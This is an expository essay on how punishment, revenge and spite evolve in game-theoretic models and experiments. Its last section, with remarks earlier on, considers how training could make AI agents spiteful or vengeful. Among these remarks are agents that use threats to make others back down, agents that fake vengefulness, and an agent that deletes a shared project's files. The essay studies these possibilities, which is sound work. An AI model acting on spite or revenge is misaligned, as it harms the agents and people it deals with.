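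Players can also pay into a fund before the game, and the fund then fines the defectors. Its supporters pay in every round, whereas a punisher who acts alone pays only when somebody defects. This makes second-order free riding, or leaving others to pay for punishment, more tempting. But it also makes these free riders easier to spot, even when everybody contributes in the game itself.

*The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (Ohdaira, 2022) shows how much the fixed contribution to a punishment pool matters. Ohdaira simulated 1,000 players in a ring, each connected to its neighbours, with no penalty for failing to support the pool. Cooperators who didn't contribute to the pool took over almost the entire ring. When players punished individually instead, punishers and non-punishing cooperators were about equally common. Ohdaira then had players contribute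 to the pool only if they were earning less than their neighbours, with a probability that rose with the gap. Under this rule, punishers outnumbered the other cooperators.

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) models a punishment pool that fines both defectors and second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not pay into the pool. In groups of nine, punishing institutions evolve only if both face substantial fines. If too little of the pool is spent on fining second-order free riders, they outcompete the supporters who pay into it, and if almost all of it is, defectors go largely unpunished. Institutions evolve more easily if supporters get their contributions back when there is nobody to punish. The simulations start with a random mixture of strategies and the equations with equal shares of each, so they show that such institutions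 can prevail in a mixed population, but not that a few supporters could establish one.

Coordination can lower the risk to the first punishers without a permanent fund. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish collectively. In the worked example, a lone punisher among defectors loses 0.4 instead of 4.4 if it waits until another will join it. However, the invasion threshold rises slightly, to 29%, because defectors that meet only one punisher now go unpunished.

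### Reputation, small groups and feedback

If players know who punishes, a punisher may not have to punish at all. Suppose everyone else in the worked example contributes when a known punisher is in the group and defects otherwise. A punisher then always earns 2, while the others earn 2 only when grouped with a punisher. Even the first punisher does better than the rest, so there is no invasion threshold. But this works only if the other players respond to reputations. Among players that defect regardless, the first punisher still loses 4.4. Bluffers can also benefit by acquiring a reputation for punishing that they never have to prove.

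Punishers are more likely to cross the threshold by chance in small, isolated communities. Suppose that 10% of a large population are punishers, and that the population splits at random into isolated communities whose members play in groups of five. A community of ten needs three punishers to cross the threshold, and 7% of such communities will have at least that many. A community of a hundred needs 28, and fewer than one in a million will have enough. The communities that become cooperative earn 2 per game while the others earn nothing, so they can spread if successful communities grow or others copy them.

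Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, use a similar process, competition between communities, to explain how punishers survive the second-order free riders. When defectors make up 1% of a community in the worked example, a punisher falls behind a non-punishing cooperator by 0.04 per game. Without punishers, a contributor falls behind a defector by 0.4, however few defectors there are. Competition between communities can therefore outweigh the small disadvantage of punishing, even where that competition is too weak to sustain cooperation without punishment. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can recruit much cooperation without competition between groups.

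A fixed neighbourhood has some of the same benefits. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) simulates players who interact only with those near them. Cooperators who don't punish can then face defectors without punishers nearby, and they lose ground that punishers would have held.

The payoff of punishing may also change with the amount of cooperation around. Wang, Song and colleagues, in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (2023), model a separate population of overseers, each of which watches one player and decides in advance whether it will punish a defection. Let y be the share of players that cooperate, α the cost of punishing, and δ_C and δ_D the extra payoff an overseer gets from the environment for being a punisher when its player cooperates or defects.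 Punishment spreads when

δ_C y + (δ_D − α)(1 − y) > 0.

Cooperation spreads when enough overseers punish, which means more than 0.4/3, or 13%, with the payoffs of the worked example. If δ_C is positive and δ_D exceeds α, the system always ends with full punishment and full cooperation. This is unsurprising, because these conditions assume that overseers always gain from punishing. Somebody must supply that gain, such as a marketplace that pays its moderators well enough. If overseers gain from punishing only where cooperation is already common, either full cooperation or full defection can last, depending on the starting point, as with the original punishers. If they gain only where defection is common, the system cycles. Overseers stop punishing once everybody cooperates, defectors return, and punishing becomes profitable again.

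### When defectors strike back

All of these models assume that defectors accept their fines. Suppose instead that, in the worked example, each defector strikes back at every punisher in its group, paying 1 to make the punisher lose 2. The average payoffs become

punisher: 14.4x − 12.4

defector: −13.6x

If defectors retaliate, the invasion threshold rises from 27.5% to about 44%, and a lone punisher among them loses 12.4. But a defector that accepts its fines averages −9.6x, and one that retaliates does worse, because the group never meets again and retaliation gains it nothing. Selection would therefore remove the retaliators, and the threshold would fall back to 27.5%.

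Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (2012), criticises earlier models, including one of his own, for assuming that targets retaliate in situations where retaliation could not have evolved. His new model has groups of three that stay together for many rounds. Retaliators never contribute, and they strike back at anyone who punishes them. Punishers stop punishing as soon as anyone strikes back, but they keep contributing as long as at least one other member does.

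Consider a retaliator in a group with two of these punishers, where punishing and striking back both cost 1 and make the target lose 3. In the first round the retaliator loses 6 in fines and spends 2 on striking back. After that nobody punishes it. If contributing costs 1 per round, it has saved 8 by the eighth round and is ahead from then on. In general, retaliators can invade a population of these punishers if the chance of another round exceeds

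1 − c / (2(k + f)),

which is 0.875 here. Long relationships, which make it easier for two players to sustain cooperation, also make it more worthwhile to frighten off a punisher.

This result depends on the punishers' behaviour. The retaliator would lose 8 in every round if they kept punishing after the first blow, and would have nothing left to exploit if they stopped contributing. Wolff chose these strategies because they resemble what people do in Western laboratories, and he does not claim that they would evolve if every other strategy were available. An agent with an inherited taste for vengeance might be much harder to deter.

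In Wolff's model, punishers can break up a population of defectors by making reluctant cooperators contribute. Conditional cooperators who never punish can then replace the punishers and coexist with some defectors. But if new strategies keep appearing, however rarely, punishment cannot sustain full cooperation.

Wolff's punishers give up after one act of retaliation, so he explains why a target would retaliate but not why two agents would keep punishing each other. Other theory suggests that they wouldn't. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) cite models of endless two-player games in which the best reply to a partner's punishment is to stop cooperating rather than to punish in return. They also cite a model of groups that meet once, in which the chance to retaliate undermines cooperation and hiding the punisher's identity helps to protect it. Designers then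 face a dilemma, since hiding punishers' identities also prevents them from building a reputation.

### The feuds people start

People punish even in groups they will never meet again. In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students in groups of four that changed after every round. Players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from any of them. The targets could not retaliate. About 84% of players punished at least once, and contributions rose when punishment was possible and declined when it wasn't.

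In a 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Targets retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. The prospect of retaliation was enough to discourage punishers, even without long feuds.

With more punishment stages, the results depend on the rules. Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann let the stages continue for as long as group members kept punishing and could still afford to. According to Fehl and colleagues, only about 7% of these groups went on long enough for a feud to be possible. Players could spend all their remaining money on one punishment, so punishers risked severe retaliation, and many players avoided that risk by not punishing.

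Fehl and colleagues capped each punishment and gave players more time to retaliate. In their experiment, 96 biology students played in groups of four. Each could contribute €1 to a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Five rounds of punishment followed, in which a player could spend up to €1 to punish each groupmate, who lost three times as much. Everybody saw who had punished whom. The students did this three times with new groupmates, starting with €20 each.

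In the first round of punishment, contributors spent the most, and they targeted those who had not contributed. Later punishment depended heavily on who had just punished whom, and larger fines provoked larger fines in return. Feuds were especially likely when the first punishment was unjustified or ambiguous. A few students waited to punish until the last round, when nobody could retaliate. In each of the second and third games, 10 of the 96 students accounted for the rise in spending at the end, and they were often avenging fines from several rounds earlier.

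The share of players who contributed nevertheless rose from 48% in the first game to 72% in the third. Every group had the chance to punish, so the experiment cannot show how much of the rise punishment caused. Students finished with €13.41 on average, compared with the €21.80 each would have had if their group had always cooperated and never punished. Given how often students actually contributed, punishing and being fined cost each of them nearly €8.

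Another 42 students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, where each could pay a fixed €0.50 to take €1.50 from the other. They rarely punished and feuds were scarce, but they still averaged only €15.40 from the same starting sum. They had 25 rounds in which to punish instead of 15, so even infrequent punishment added up.

Anna Dreber and colleagues found in 2008 that punishment did not raise average earnings in two-player games either. They added a punishment option to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 104 participants, and cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of moves in one version and from 43% to 60% in another. The players who earned the most hardly ever punished, and tended to play much like tit-for-tat. All these players were people, though experimenters have since put language models into public goods games.

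### Punishing the cooperators

In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game in 16 cities. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. When players could punish each other, those in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6.

Researchers disagree about how much antisocial punishment is revenge. A low contributor who is fined in one round may punish a high contributor in the next, guessing that the fine came from a high contributor. Wolff notes that previous fines strongly predicted antisocial punishment in the 16-city study, and that experiments designed to separate revenge from unprovoked punishment found no unprovoked cases. However, none of those experiments took place in the cities with high rates of antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak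 (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, conclude from the cross-cultural evidence that explicit retaliation cannot explain all of it. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* proposes instead that people are less likely to punish cooperators they see as members of their own group, and that who counts as a member varies with social and economic conditions.

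Rand and Nowak looked for an evolutionary explanation in the game that players can opt out of. Earlier models had let only contributors punish and only defectors be punished. Rand and Nowak let contributors, defectors and non-participants each punish any of the three groups, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. Averaged over 100,000 random sets of payoffs, cooperation was 34% without punishment, 87% when contributors could punish only defectors and no one else could punish, and 34% again when all 24 strategies were available.

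The reason is the cycle that Hauert and colleagues described, in which cooperators replace non-participants, defectors replace cooperators, and non-participants replace defectors. Contributors who punish defectors can stop the cycle at cooperation, but non-participants who punish cooperators can stop it just as well at non-participation, and defectors who punish non-participants can stop it at defection. Punishment therefore stabilizes whatever behavior is already common, as Boyd and Richerson's result implies. This effect was stronger when fines were heavy. In the cases where cooperation exceeded 65%, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 over all cases.

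Rand and Nowak's model attributes most punishment of cooperators to non-participants, even though they have chosen to stay out. To test this, Rand and Nowak recruited people online to play both an optional and a compulsory game. Those who opted out of the optional game contributed less in the compulsory one and punished high contributors more. This fits the prediction, but Rand and Nowak acknowledge that other explanations would fit too.

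García and Traulsen (2025) show in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the outcome depends heavily on whether non-participants can punish. If non-participants cannot monitor the game, punish or be punished, 9 of the 24 strategies remain. These still include defectors who punish cooperators. With strong selection, cooperation returns to the level of the original four-strategy model. Whether this restriction is realistic depends on the situation. An AI agent that declines to join a shared project may lose access to it, or may still be able to delete the project's files.

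In Rand and Nowak's compulsory game, where nobody can opt out, defectors who punish cooperators are always the most common type.

Pools are open to the same abuse, since defectors can fund one that fines contributors. In Salahshour's model, this happens when contributions to the common project bring little return but money in the punishment pool is highly effective, or when joining a pool costs very little. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) compares pools that players can see before deciding whether to contribute with pools that they can't. When the pools are hidden, allowing antisocial ones reduces cooperation by about 6%. These antisocial pools never become common, but they help other defectors displace the cooperators.

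Visible pools change the outcome. Many players then become opportunists, which pay for no pool but contribute whenever they see one that punishes defectors. With groups of five and a multiplier of 3, a supporter of such a pool pays 0.7 and earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of its four groupmates is a supporter, and nothing otherwise. If x is the opportunists' share, the two do equally well when

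2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3,

or at x = 77%. The remaining 23% are enough to put a supporter in 73% of groups. If supporters become rarer, more opportunists find themselves in groups without one, and supporting the pool pays better again. Second-order free riding therefore limits the number of supporters without eliminating them. A player that funds an antisocial pool does worse than either type and cannot invade, and cooperation no longer depends on a right to leave.

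Salahshour notes that records of individual behaviour can also protect cooperation from antisocial punishers. However, players have to agree on how to interpret those records. Models of reputation usually give all players the same rule for deciding who deserves a bad reputation. In García and Traulsen's (2025) simulations, each player could adopt any of 16 such rules and any of four ways of acting on the results. Players who behaved alike but judged others differently earned the same payoffs, so the rules drifted at random and cooperation collapsed.

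## Why might selection favour a taste for revenge over calculated deterrence?

An avenger and a calculating deterrer receive the same payoff if they punish on the same occasions. A taste for revenge can therefore spread only if it changes what an agent does or how others treat it.

### Selection on preferences

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari described in 1992. An agent chooses the action a that maximises its utility U(a), but its type spreads or declines according to the material payoff π(a). For a pure calculator, U and π are the same. An avenger's U also includes satisfaction from harming whoever wronged it, and this satisfaction adds nothing to π.

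An avenger may earn more overall than a calculator if others are more careful around avengers, even though the avenger makes the worse choice in any given situation. If others treated both types alike, the calculator would win because it always picks the action with the highest payoff.

### Why a calculating victim cannot make threats

Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, model the question with a trust game. Suppose a client agent can hire a contractor agent and pay it in advance. If the client doesn't hire, both get 0. If the client hires and the contractor does the work, each gets 1. If the contractor keeps the money and does nothing, it gets 2 and the client gets −1. The two will never meet again, so the contractor does better by cheating. The client therefore doesn't hire, and both get 0.

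Now the client can punish a contractor that cheats, but punishing lowers the client's own payoff and cannot recover its loss. A client that cares only about its payoff will therefore not punish. The contractor can work this out in advance, so the client's threats don't deter it. But a client that values revenge would carry out the threat. A contractor that knows this will do the work, so the client can safely hire it and earn 1. The taste for revenge is a commitment device, which changes what others do now by making it credible that the client will later take an action that lowers its own payoff. If the threat always works, the client never has to carry it out.

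The argument assumes that punishing brings the client no later benefit. If future contractors can find out what happened to the last cheat, a calculating client has a reason to punish too. Spending 0.6 on punishment is worthwhile if it leads to one more successful deal, which pays 1. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* finds that retaliation can evolve as a way to build a reputation if others can observe recent punishments at some cost. A taste for revenge is more useful where records are missing or the relationship is about to end.

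The argument also relies on two assumptions that may not hold. Contractors must be able to recognise a vengeful client, and the client must gain more from deterring cheating than it loses by taking revenge on contractors who cheat anyway.

A kind contractor would do the work without any threat if it valued the client's payoff more than half as much as its own. But a less kind contractor would earn 2 from the same client instead of 1, so selection would gradually eliminate kindness. Vengeful clients can prevent this by lowering the payoff from unkindness. Punishing also lowers their own payoff, so Friedman and Singh ask what keeps vengeful clients from dying out too.

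### How vengeful an agent must be

In their model, a client that a contractor has cheated chooses an amount of harm h, and each unit of harm costs the client c. Its utility is

U = −1 − ch + v ln h,

where v measures its vengefulness. The logarithm makes each further unit of harm less satisfying than the last. The client stops when one more unit would cost as much as it is worth, so v/h = c, or h = v/c. It therefore spends ch = v on revenge and ends up with a payoff of −1 − v, while the cheat keeps 2 − v/c. The contractor prefers to do the work if 1 is more than 2 − v/c, which means that

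v > c.

If c = 0.5, a client with v = 0.3 would inflict 0.6 of harm. A cheat would still keep 1.4, more than the 1 it could earn honestly, so the threat would not deter it. If the client hired anyway, it would lose 1.3, while a client that never punishes would lose only 1. At the same c, a client with v = 0.6 would inflict 1.2 of harm. A cheat would keep only 0.8, so the contractor does the work and both earn 1.

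The logarithm is only a convenience, because the main results hold for any taste that leads a more vengeful client to spend more and do more harm, as long as the range of possible harm is wide enough.

The order of moves matters more. In an earlier draft on the subject, Friedman and Singh (2003) also consider a game in which both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and both may take revenge. Even if everyone has v > c, cooperating pays only if the share of agents that already cooperate exceeds

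(1 + 1/v) / (1 + 1/c).

With c = 0.5, this share is 89% at v = 0.6 and 50% at v = 2. Below it, cooperators meet too many cheats and lose too much by taking revenge. A threat that easily deters a contractor who moves second may therefore do little when two agents move at the same time.

### Why a little vengefulness is worse than none

The condition v > c causes difficulty for a trait that grows gradually. Suppose contractors see exactly how vengeful each client is, but every agent does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time. A client may hire by accident, for instance, or a contractor may fail to deliver work that it meant to do. With c = 0.5, the model gives these averages:

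| Client's vengefulness v | What the contractor tries to do | Client's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cheat | −0.045 |
| 0.3 | Cheat | −0.059 |
| 0.6 | Work | 0.827 |
| 2 | Work | 0.760 |

A client with v = 0.3 deters nobody, but it still gives up some of its own payoff to take revenge whenever it hires by accident and the contractor cheats. It therefore does worse than a client with no taste for revenge. If selection acts on small differences, it will push any client that starts below the deterrence threshold towards zero. Above the threshold, a client with v = 2 gives up more payoff than it needs to when punishing contractors that failed by accident, so selection pushes it down towards the least vengefulness that still deters. Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, call this the threshold problem: strong vengefulness can be advantageous, but it is hard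 to see how it could evolve from weak vengefulness.

Friedman and Singh look for a solution in small groups, whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a cheat in such a group also loses future business worth 0.5. Revenge then only has to take away the other 0.5, so a client needs v above 0.25 instead of 0.5. A mild taste for revenge could become established inside the group and later grow strong enough to deter outsiders. They also treat norms about vengeance as traits of the group, and argue that groups would adjust these norms towards the level that serves their members best.

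An essay in Undark (2018) suggests that punishment may also have existed before it brought any social benefit, and points out that people have used it to oppress minorities and control conquered populations. A readiness to harm rivals that evolved for another purpose could have helped the first avengers pass the threshold.

AI agents may cross the threshold more easily. Friedman and Singh assume that large jumps in a trait are rare, as they are for height or running speed. But a developer can make an agent much more vengeful by changing one line of its system prompt, and a model trained on human writing may already have some taste for revenge.

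### The advantage of only looking vengeful

Contractors respond to how vengeful a client appears to be. With the payoffs in the table, a client that looked like the v = 0.6 type but never took revenge would average 0.855. That is more than the real avenger's 0.827, because the imitator avoids the losses from punishing accidental failures, and far more than the −0.045 of an openly harmless client.

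Friedman and Singh compare this mimicry problem to one in butterflies. Monarch caterpillars feed on toxic milkweed, which makes the butterflies unpleasant to eat, and birds learn to avoid their orange and black markings. Viceroy butterflies have evolved almost the same markings. If viceroys are edible, they get the monarch's protection without having to tolerate a toxic diet. Once they become common, however, a hungry bird does better to bite first and spit out the bad ones. Monarchs and viceroys can then coexist only if monarchs survive being bitten. Viceroys may also become unpalatable themselves, and Friedman and Singh consider the field evidence inconclusive.

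If many clients only pretended to be vengeful, contractors would start testing them by cheating. A real avenger would then lose 1 each time it was cheated and a further v taking revenge, because the mimics would have spoiled the reputation that used to protect it. Mimicry should be especially easy for language-model agents, which can write a fierce threat with no more effort than a polite request. A record of carrying out threats is harder to fake, but a calculating agent could build one too.

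### Two stable outcomes

*Equilibrium vengeance* allows for contractors that misjudge their clients. Suppose that clients have either v = 0 or v = 2, and that contractors mistake a client's type 10% of the time. If c = 0.5 and the accident rate is again 5%, the outcome depends on how common the avengers are.

When avengers are very rare, one possible outcome is that contractors cheat everyone and clients avoid hiring. A second outcome is possible over part of this range and up to an avenger share of 13.6%. In this outcome, avengers hire, harmless clients do not, and contractors work only for clients that look vengeful. Avengers then average a payoff of 0.418 and harmless clients −0.036, so avengers become more common. Avengers also do better between 13.6% and 75%, where contractors sometimes cheat clients that look harmless. Above 75%, contractors work for everyone, because even a client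 that looks harmless is too likely to be an avenger. Harmless clients then average 0.855 and avengers 0.760, so avengers become less common.

Avengers and harmless clients can earn the same only when avengers make up 75% of clients. A quarter of the clients that look harmless are then avengers. An avenger with v = 2 inflicts 4 units of harm, so a contractor that cheats a client that looks harmless expects to lose 1 unit, exactly what it gains by cheating. Contractors therefore have no reason to prefer either choice, and if they cheat about 8% of clients that look harmless, both types of client average 0.73. The harmless clients resemble the second-order free riders in the public goods game, since they benefit from threats that other clients carry out at a loss to themselves.

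This calculation holds vengefulness fixed at 2. In the full model it also evolves, and a client that becomes more vengeful is easier to recognise but spends more on each cheat. Friedman and Singh assume that contractors misjudge a client with probability

a = ½ exp(−kv²),

where a larger k means sharper perception. With k = 0.4, contractors misjudge a client with v = 0.6 about 43% of the time and one with v = 2 about 10% of the time. A client whose vengefulness is barely above c therefore gets little protection, because contractors can hardly tell it from a harmless one.

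The full model has two long-run equilibria. In one, there are no avengers and, apart from rare accidents, no gains from trade. In the other, avengers and harmless clients coexist and both benefit from cooperation. The equilibrium without avengers exists regardless of how much punishing harms the punisher or how clearly contractors see. The cooperative equilibrium exists only if accidents make up less than about 23% of moves at k = 0.5 and 13% at k = 0.1.

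Making revenge more expensive raises the share of avengers in the cooperative equilibrium. If c doubles to 1 in the example with v fixed at 2, each avenger does half as much harm for the same money, and avengers must make up 90% of clients instead of 75% for deterrence to work. Sharper perception makes each avenger less vengeful, so agents that could inspect one another's dispositions would need a weaker taste for revenge to deter.

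Friedman and Singh leave open whether populations would reach the cooperative equilibrium. Their simulations approach it on average over time, but only from nearby starting points. They also treat k as fixed, although mimics would gain by making avengers harder to recognise, and contractors by recognising them better. They say this problem remains unsolved for large populations without small groups.

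### When nobody can see the motive

If contractors cannot tell the types apart at all, the advantage of being vengeful disappears. A client with v = 2 then averages 0.095 less than a harmless one, whether contractors are working for everyone or cheating everyone. Vengeful clients may still deter cheating if there are enough of them, but harmless clients benefit just as much without this loss.

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, proves a general result of this kind for pairs of agents that meet at random. When agents can observe each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning it gives the highest possible payoff. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so no agent could earn more by changing only its own action. In the trust game, the client therefore does not hire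 in the stable outcome. However, even a slight chance of observing preferences can make some inefficient outcomes unstable.

This result need not hold when agents interact in small groups. Herold's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* models groups that form at random and are occasionally remixed. Agents that like to punish can survive in this model even though nobody can observe preferences and pairs within each group meet anonymously.

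Suppose clients in the trust game are put in random groups of five and have to hire. Contractors know how many avengers a group contains but not which clients they are, and nobody makes mistakes. With c = 0.5 and v = 2, a cheat expects to lose 4/5 to revenge if the group has one avenger, which is too little to deter it, and 8/5 if the group has two, which is enough. In a group with at least two avengers, everyone gets 1. In any other group, an avenger gets −3 and a harmless client −1. An avenger needs only one other avenger in its group to be safe, whereas a harmless client needs two. The invasion threshold in this example is 20%. Below it, avengers are usually alone in their groups and die out. Above it, they are more often in protected groups than harmless clients are, and they take over.

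Herold reports that agents punishing hostile behaviour also either take over the population or disappear. Agents that reward kindness can invade a selfish population but never replace it entirely. A culture of punishment may therefore be harder to start than a culture of reward, but more likely to extend to the whole population once established.

In very small populations, revenge can also spread even if it deters no one, because it lowers a rival's score by more than the avenger's own and so improves the avenger's relative standing.

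### Why a taste and not a rule

An agent could also get the benefits of vengeance by following the rule "always punish a cheat" without wanting revenge. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises this as an objection to the indirect approach. Models of this kind usually assume that an agent always plays an equilibrium suited to its preferences, which restricts the strategies it can use. Without this restriction, selection may no longer favour a concern for other agents' payoffs, whether kind or hostile, because an agent with purely selfish preferences could have the right behaviour built in.

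The paper defends the indirect approach on the grounds that complex strategies are harder to store and learn. In a single game, a fixed action is the simplest strategy, and selection favours it. But an agent that faces many different games would need a separate rule for each. If each rule takes enough memory or effort to learn, a general preference can do better than a long list of rules. In Friedman and Singh's model, for example, a client with a given v can work out how much harm to inflict for any value of c, the payoff it gives up per unit of harm, without learning a new rule whenever c changes.

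An agent with a general taste for revenge will also take revenge in situations where it was never useful. A rule for punishing contractors that keep the money doesn't cover a colleague that overwrites a file by mistake, but an agent that wants to harm whoever wronged it may treat the colleague as another cheat.

### Flexible thieves and stubborn victims

A potential wrongdoer that can learn may not need to read its victim's motives, because it can find out by experience that the victim always hits back. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) simulated agents that could steal and punish. The agents used Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of the reward that each action brings. These rewards were subjective and could differ from the agents' real gains, so an agent might, for example, get an internal reward for punishing a thief. Agents reproduced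 in proportion to their real gains, so the internal rewards evolved over generations while behaviour changed within a lifetime.

The agents typically evolved such a strong bias towards punishing thieves that they could not unlearn it through experience. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough that they quickly learned when stealing was safe and exploited victims that didn't punish.

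Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, explain this pattern using evolutionary analysis, learning simulations and experiments. Their game has two equilibria. Either the victim always punishes and the thief doesn't steal, or the thief always steals and the victim doesn't punish. When both can learn, the equilibrium they reach depends on who gives in first.

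Suppose a thief can take 2 points from the same victim in every round, and the victim can give up 1 point to deduct 3 from the thief. At first, the thief steals at random half the time and the victim punishes half the thefts at random. A theft earns the thief 2 points if the victim doesn't punish it and −1 if the victim does, an average of 0.5, so the thief learns to steal more. After a theft, the victim ends up with −3 if it punishes and −2 if it doesn't, so it learns to punish less. As punishment becomes rarer, the thief gains more from stealing, until it steals in every round and the victim never punishes.

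If the victim also gets an internal reward worth 2 for punishing, punishing feels like −1 instead of −3, so the victim learns to do it every time. The thief then loses 1 with each theft and eventually stops. If the thief takes ten thefts to learn this, the victim loses a total of 30 points. A victim that gives in from the start loses 2 every round, so it has lost more than that by the sixteenth round.

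A thief gains much less from a fixed urge to steal than a victim does from a fixed urge to punish. Against a victim that never gives in, such a thief would keep losing 1 per theft, while a flexible thief would stop and look for an easier target. According to Morris and colleagues, flexibility is valuable because opponents differ, but a flexible agent in a contest can learn to give in when it should not. Rigidity therefore evolves in the role that would otherwise give in first. If punishment were so severe that thieves usually gave in first, selection could instead favour thieves that kept stealing until their victims stopped punishing.

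In this case the taste for revenge makes up for short-sighted learning. A victim that could foresee the thief's response would accept a loss of 30 now to avoid losing 2 in every later round, even without an internal reward. In long relationships, agents that plan well should therefore have less use for an inborn taste for revenge. Planning does not help in the trust game, where the two agents meet only once and the client's ability to calculate makes its threat empty.

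MacGlashan and colleagues also ran an experiment with people and found a qualitatively similar pattern, in which people were flexible about stealing but not about punishing. But outside these games, the targets of punishment do not always learn as the simulated thieves do. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which defectors responded to light but not harsh punishment, or responded only in early rounds. They also cite a meta-analysis covering 18 societies, which found that the possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy societies with high trust. It also found signs that journals had favoured studies in which punishment worked.

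### What people want from revenge

If people have a taste for revenge because revenge once deterred others, they can punish without thinking about deterrence. Someone who punishes to deter should be harsher when offenders are less likely to be caught. If a cheat gains 1 and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 2 to deter cheating. In 2002, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson tested whether people punish this way by asking them to recommend sentences for described offences. The recommended sentences depended strongly on how serious the offence was and hardly at all on the chance of detection, even among people who said they supported deterrence.

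The hidden punishments in Crockett and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, as does everyday behaviour. Friedman and Singh observe that people take revenge on strangers they will never meet again, yet often forgive a culprit who sincerely apologises. The threat in a repeated game would require sparing the stranger and punishing the culprit despite the apology. But the evidence mainly shows that people do not calculate deterrence each time they punish, and several different histories could have produced a taste for revenge.

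In *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, Bone and Raihani used a game in which one player could steal from another to separate revenge from an alternative motive, the wish for equality, and found that both lead people to punish. If the thief is still poorer than the victim after stealing, a desire for revenge gives the victim a reason to punish, but a desire for equality alone does not.

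People may also want the wrongdoer to learn something. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions the view that people punish purely from an intuitive sense of desert. It cites a 2014 study by Funk and colleagues, in which participants were more satisfied with a punishment when the offender responded to it than when they heard nothing. If only the offender's suffering mattered, the response should have made no difference. The result does not rule out retribution, since an avenger may also want the offender to admit that the punishment was deserved, but it suggests that retribution may aim at more than harm.

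Bystanders also punish offenders, which is harder to explain as revenge because nobody has wronged them. Experimenters have found this among adults and children, in both small-scale and industrial societies. The usual explanation is that bystanders punish to keep the offender cooperating with the group, even when punishing leaves them worse off. Krasnow et al. (2016) argue that this explanation rests on doubtful assumptions about human evolution. They propose that people take an offender's treatment of somebody else as a sign of how the offender will treat them, and punish to protect themselves. In their experiment, punishers who had direct information about how the offender would treat them relied on that instead of the offender's treatment of others. Such a motive serves deterrence, and it would still operate in an anonymous laboratory game where there is nobody left to deter.

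## Which ways of training AI systems would favour spite or revenge?

A network trained to score well on chosen tasks may come to value something that merely correlated with a high score. Macé and colleagues propose four ways this could make a system spiteful. Spite may work as a commitment device, harming others may raise the score directly, the system may copy spite from people, or something it learned in training may generalise badly. They offer arguments but no experiments, so their conclusions depend heavily on what each argument assumes about the training.

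### Spite that makes others back down

A client with a taste for revenge can profit because contractors expect it to punish cheats. An agent that is hostile to everyone can gain a similar advantage in the game of Chicken. Suppose two agents want the same server, and each can yield or dare, which means insisting on going first. If both dare, neither finishes its job.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
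|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Dare | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent dares with probability p, daring earns 3(1 − p) and yielding earns 2(1 − p) + p, so daring is better by 1 − 2p. The more likely one agent is to dare, the less the other gains by daring. Economists call moves with this property strategic substitutes. Ordinary agents that cannot coordinate end up daring half the time and earn 1.5 on average.

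A spiteful agent that subtracts half of the other agent's payoff from its own always dares in this game. If the other yields, the spiteful agent values daring at 2.5 and yielding at 1. If the other dares, it values daring at 0 and yielding at −0.5. An ordinary agent that recognises the spiteful agent does best to yield and take 1. The spiteful agent then gets 3, twice what ordinary agents average among themselves.

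Two spiteful agents get nothing when they interact, so their advantage shrinks as they spread. If x is their share of the population, a spiteful agent averages 3(1 − x) and an ordinary one averages x + 1.5(1 − x). Both average 1.2 when x = 60%, by which point selection has lowered the average payoff by a fifth, from 1.5. Macé and colleagues cite two economics papers, from 2000 and 2007, for the more general result that strategic substitutes can favour spite.

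Joint work often has the opposite structure, with each agent's effort making the other's more productive. When one agent is known to be hostile and contributes little, the other contributes less too, so the hostile agent does worse because of its reputation. Training on tasks of this kind should disfavour spite.

The commitment route also requires training against opponents that can recognise a spiteful agent and change their behaviour in response. They might recognise it from its messages, its earlier moves or a name that stays the same between games. If they can't, a spiteful agent that appears among ordinary ones in the example averages 1.5, like everyone else. Opponents with fixed strategies would not back down either. Self-play, in which one network plays both sides, also suits this route poorly, because any rise in spite appears in both players and neither would yield.

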